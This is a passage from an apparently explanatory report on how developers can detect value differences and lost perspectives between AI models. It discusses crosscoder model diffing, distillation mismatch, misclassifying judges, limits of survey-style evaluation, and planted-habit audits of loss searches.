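Other methods compare the models' internal activity. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe the activity of two models with one dictionary of features, or patterns that may correspond to concepts. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one model has. When they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American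 exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature made its model express that view more strongly and had almost no effect on the other model. This is the most direct evidence that model diffing can find differences in values.

The results were not fully reliable, though. Most features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The party feature appeared in every training run of the crosscoder, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only four of five. Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that a model without an exclusive feature may still represent the same concept in a different way.

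Crosscoders are particularly poor at comparing closely related models, which a developer would need to do here. Kassem and colleagues explain that a standard crosscoder fills its limited dictionary with frequent features that both models share and represents small, rare changes poorly. They trained their version partly on the difference between the two models' activity. It found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models they tested, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, though simpler methods without a dictionary did about as well.

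### False alarms

Some apparent differences between models come from the measuring tool. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which one training penalty for a crosscoder encouraged features exclusive to one model, while another produced none. Even a real difference may not come from the training under study, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists attributing differences to fine-tuning as an open challenge for model diffing.

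A student's token probabilities can also differ from a teacher's after the student has learned everything useful from that teacher. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this mismatch from the capability gap, the teacher's score on checkable tasks minus the student's. They merged the three teachers from Open-MOPD into one model, then distilled the same teachers into it for 200 steps. The student's estimated score equalled or exceeded the teacher's at 170 of the 200 steps in mathematics, 80 in code and 129 in instruction following, but the token probabilities still differed at all of those steps.

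The CA-MOPD method reduces a teacher's influence as the student closes the capability gap and increases it again if the student's skill declines. It averaged 32.2 points on six benchmarks, compared with 31.4 for plain distillation and 31.5 for the merged model before any distillation. Part of that advantage may be due to chance, and its code scores fell below the merged model's.

This approach could do harm when applied to values. A and B can both be good advice, so a student that has stopped giving B may show no capability gap. CA-MOPD would then reduce the dissenting teacher's influence even though the difference in values remained. On contested prompts, the mismatch may be the only sign of loss, and the developer has to read the answers to tell whether it reflects a difference in values or only in wording.

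### Blind spots

Multiple-choice surveys are easy to run, but the answers may not predict what a model does in conversation. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the probabilities a model gives to survey options, the answers it writes and the percentages it reports about itself are different quantities. In Sun and colleagues' personality experiment, traits described in the prompt appeared far less reliably in free writing than in interviews. A developer should therefore also test a model by asking it for advice as a user would, in addition to asking survey questions such as whether children owe care to their parents.

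The model that judges which answer was given can misclassify some of them. Suppose the reference answers B 20% of the time and A otherwise, while the combined model always answers A. If the judge mistakes 5% of A answers for B, it will report B in 24% of the reference's answers and 5% of the combined model's, so B will seem to be 21% retained when it is completely lost. Missing some B answers distorts the ratio less if the judge misses them at the same rate for both models, but the test then needs more samples.

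Language models make mistakes when they judge which opinions a text contains. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi et al., 2026) tested them on 762 arguments for and against positions on 100 controversial topics. The models tended to overestimate how many distinct opinions a passage contained, and they misread passages that concede a point to the other side. An answer that praises professional care before advising the son to take his mother in makes this kind of concession. The benchmark tests only whether models recognise opinions, not whether they would express them.

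*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* describes an automated judge that missed an obvious defect. When the researchers added a surplus bracket to between 10% and 60% of a model's programs, the judge's score changed by at most 0.24 points, while the share of programs that a parser could read fell as low as 40%. The score changed little partly because one acceptable program in 32 attempts counted as success. No parser can check a judge of contested advice. A judge trained mostly on majority views may also treat an unfamiliar argument as unhelpful or irrelevant, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing judges' ratings with people's, especially on perspectives the judge may not know.

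Retention can be measured only for behaviours that someone has listed. Kempf and colleagues note that their evaluation can grade the differences a method finds but cannot count those it misses. Wu and Bodhwani suggest collecting perspectives that are absent from common model outputs, which in practice means asking people from the communities concerned. Otherwise the list will contain mostly behaviours that models already express.

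A developer can plant behaviours to estimate how much a search for losses misses. One team gives individual components a few harmless habits before combining them, and a second team, which doesn't know the habits, looks for what the combined model has lost. If the second team finds only a third of the planted losses, it has probably missed many unplanted ones too. The test probably underestimates how much the search misses, however. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that narrow fine-tuning leaves unrealistically clear traces, so a value that a component learned gradually from varied data could be harder to find than a planted habit.
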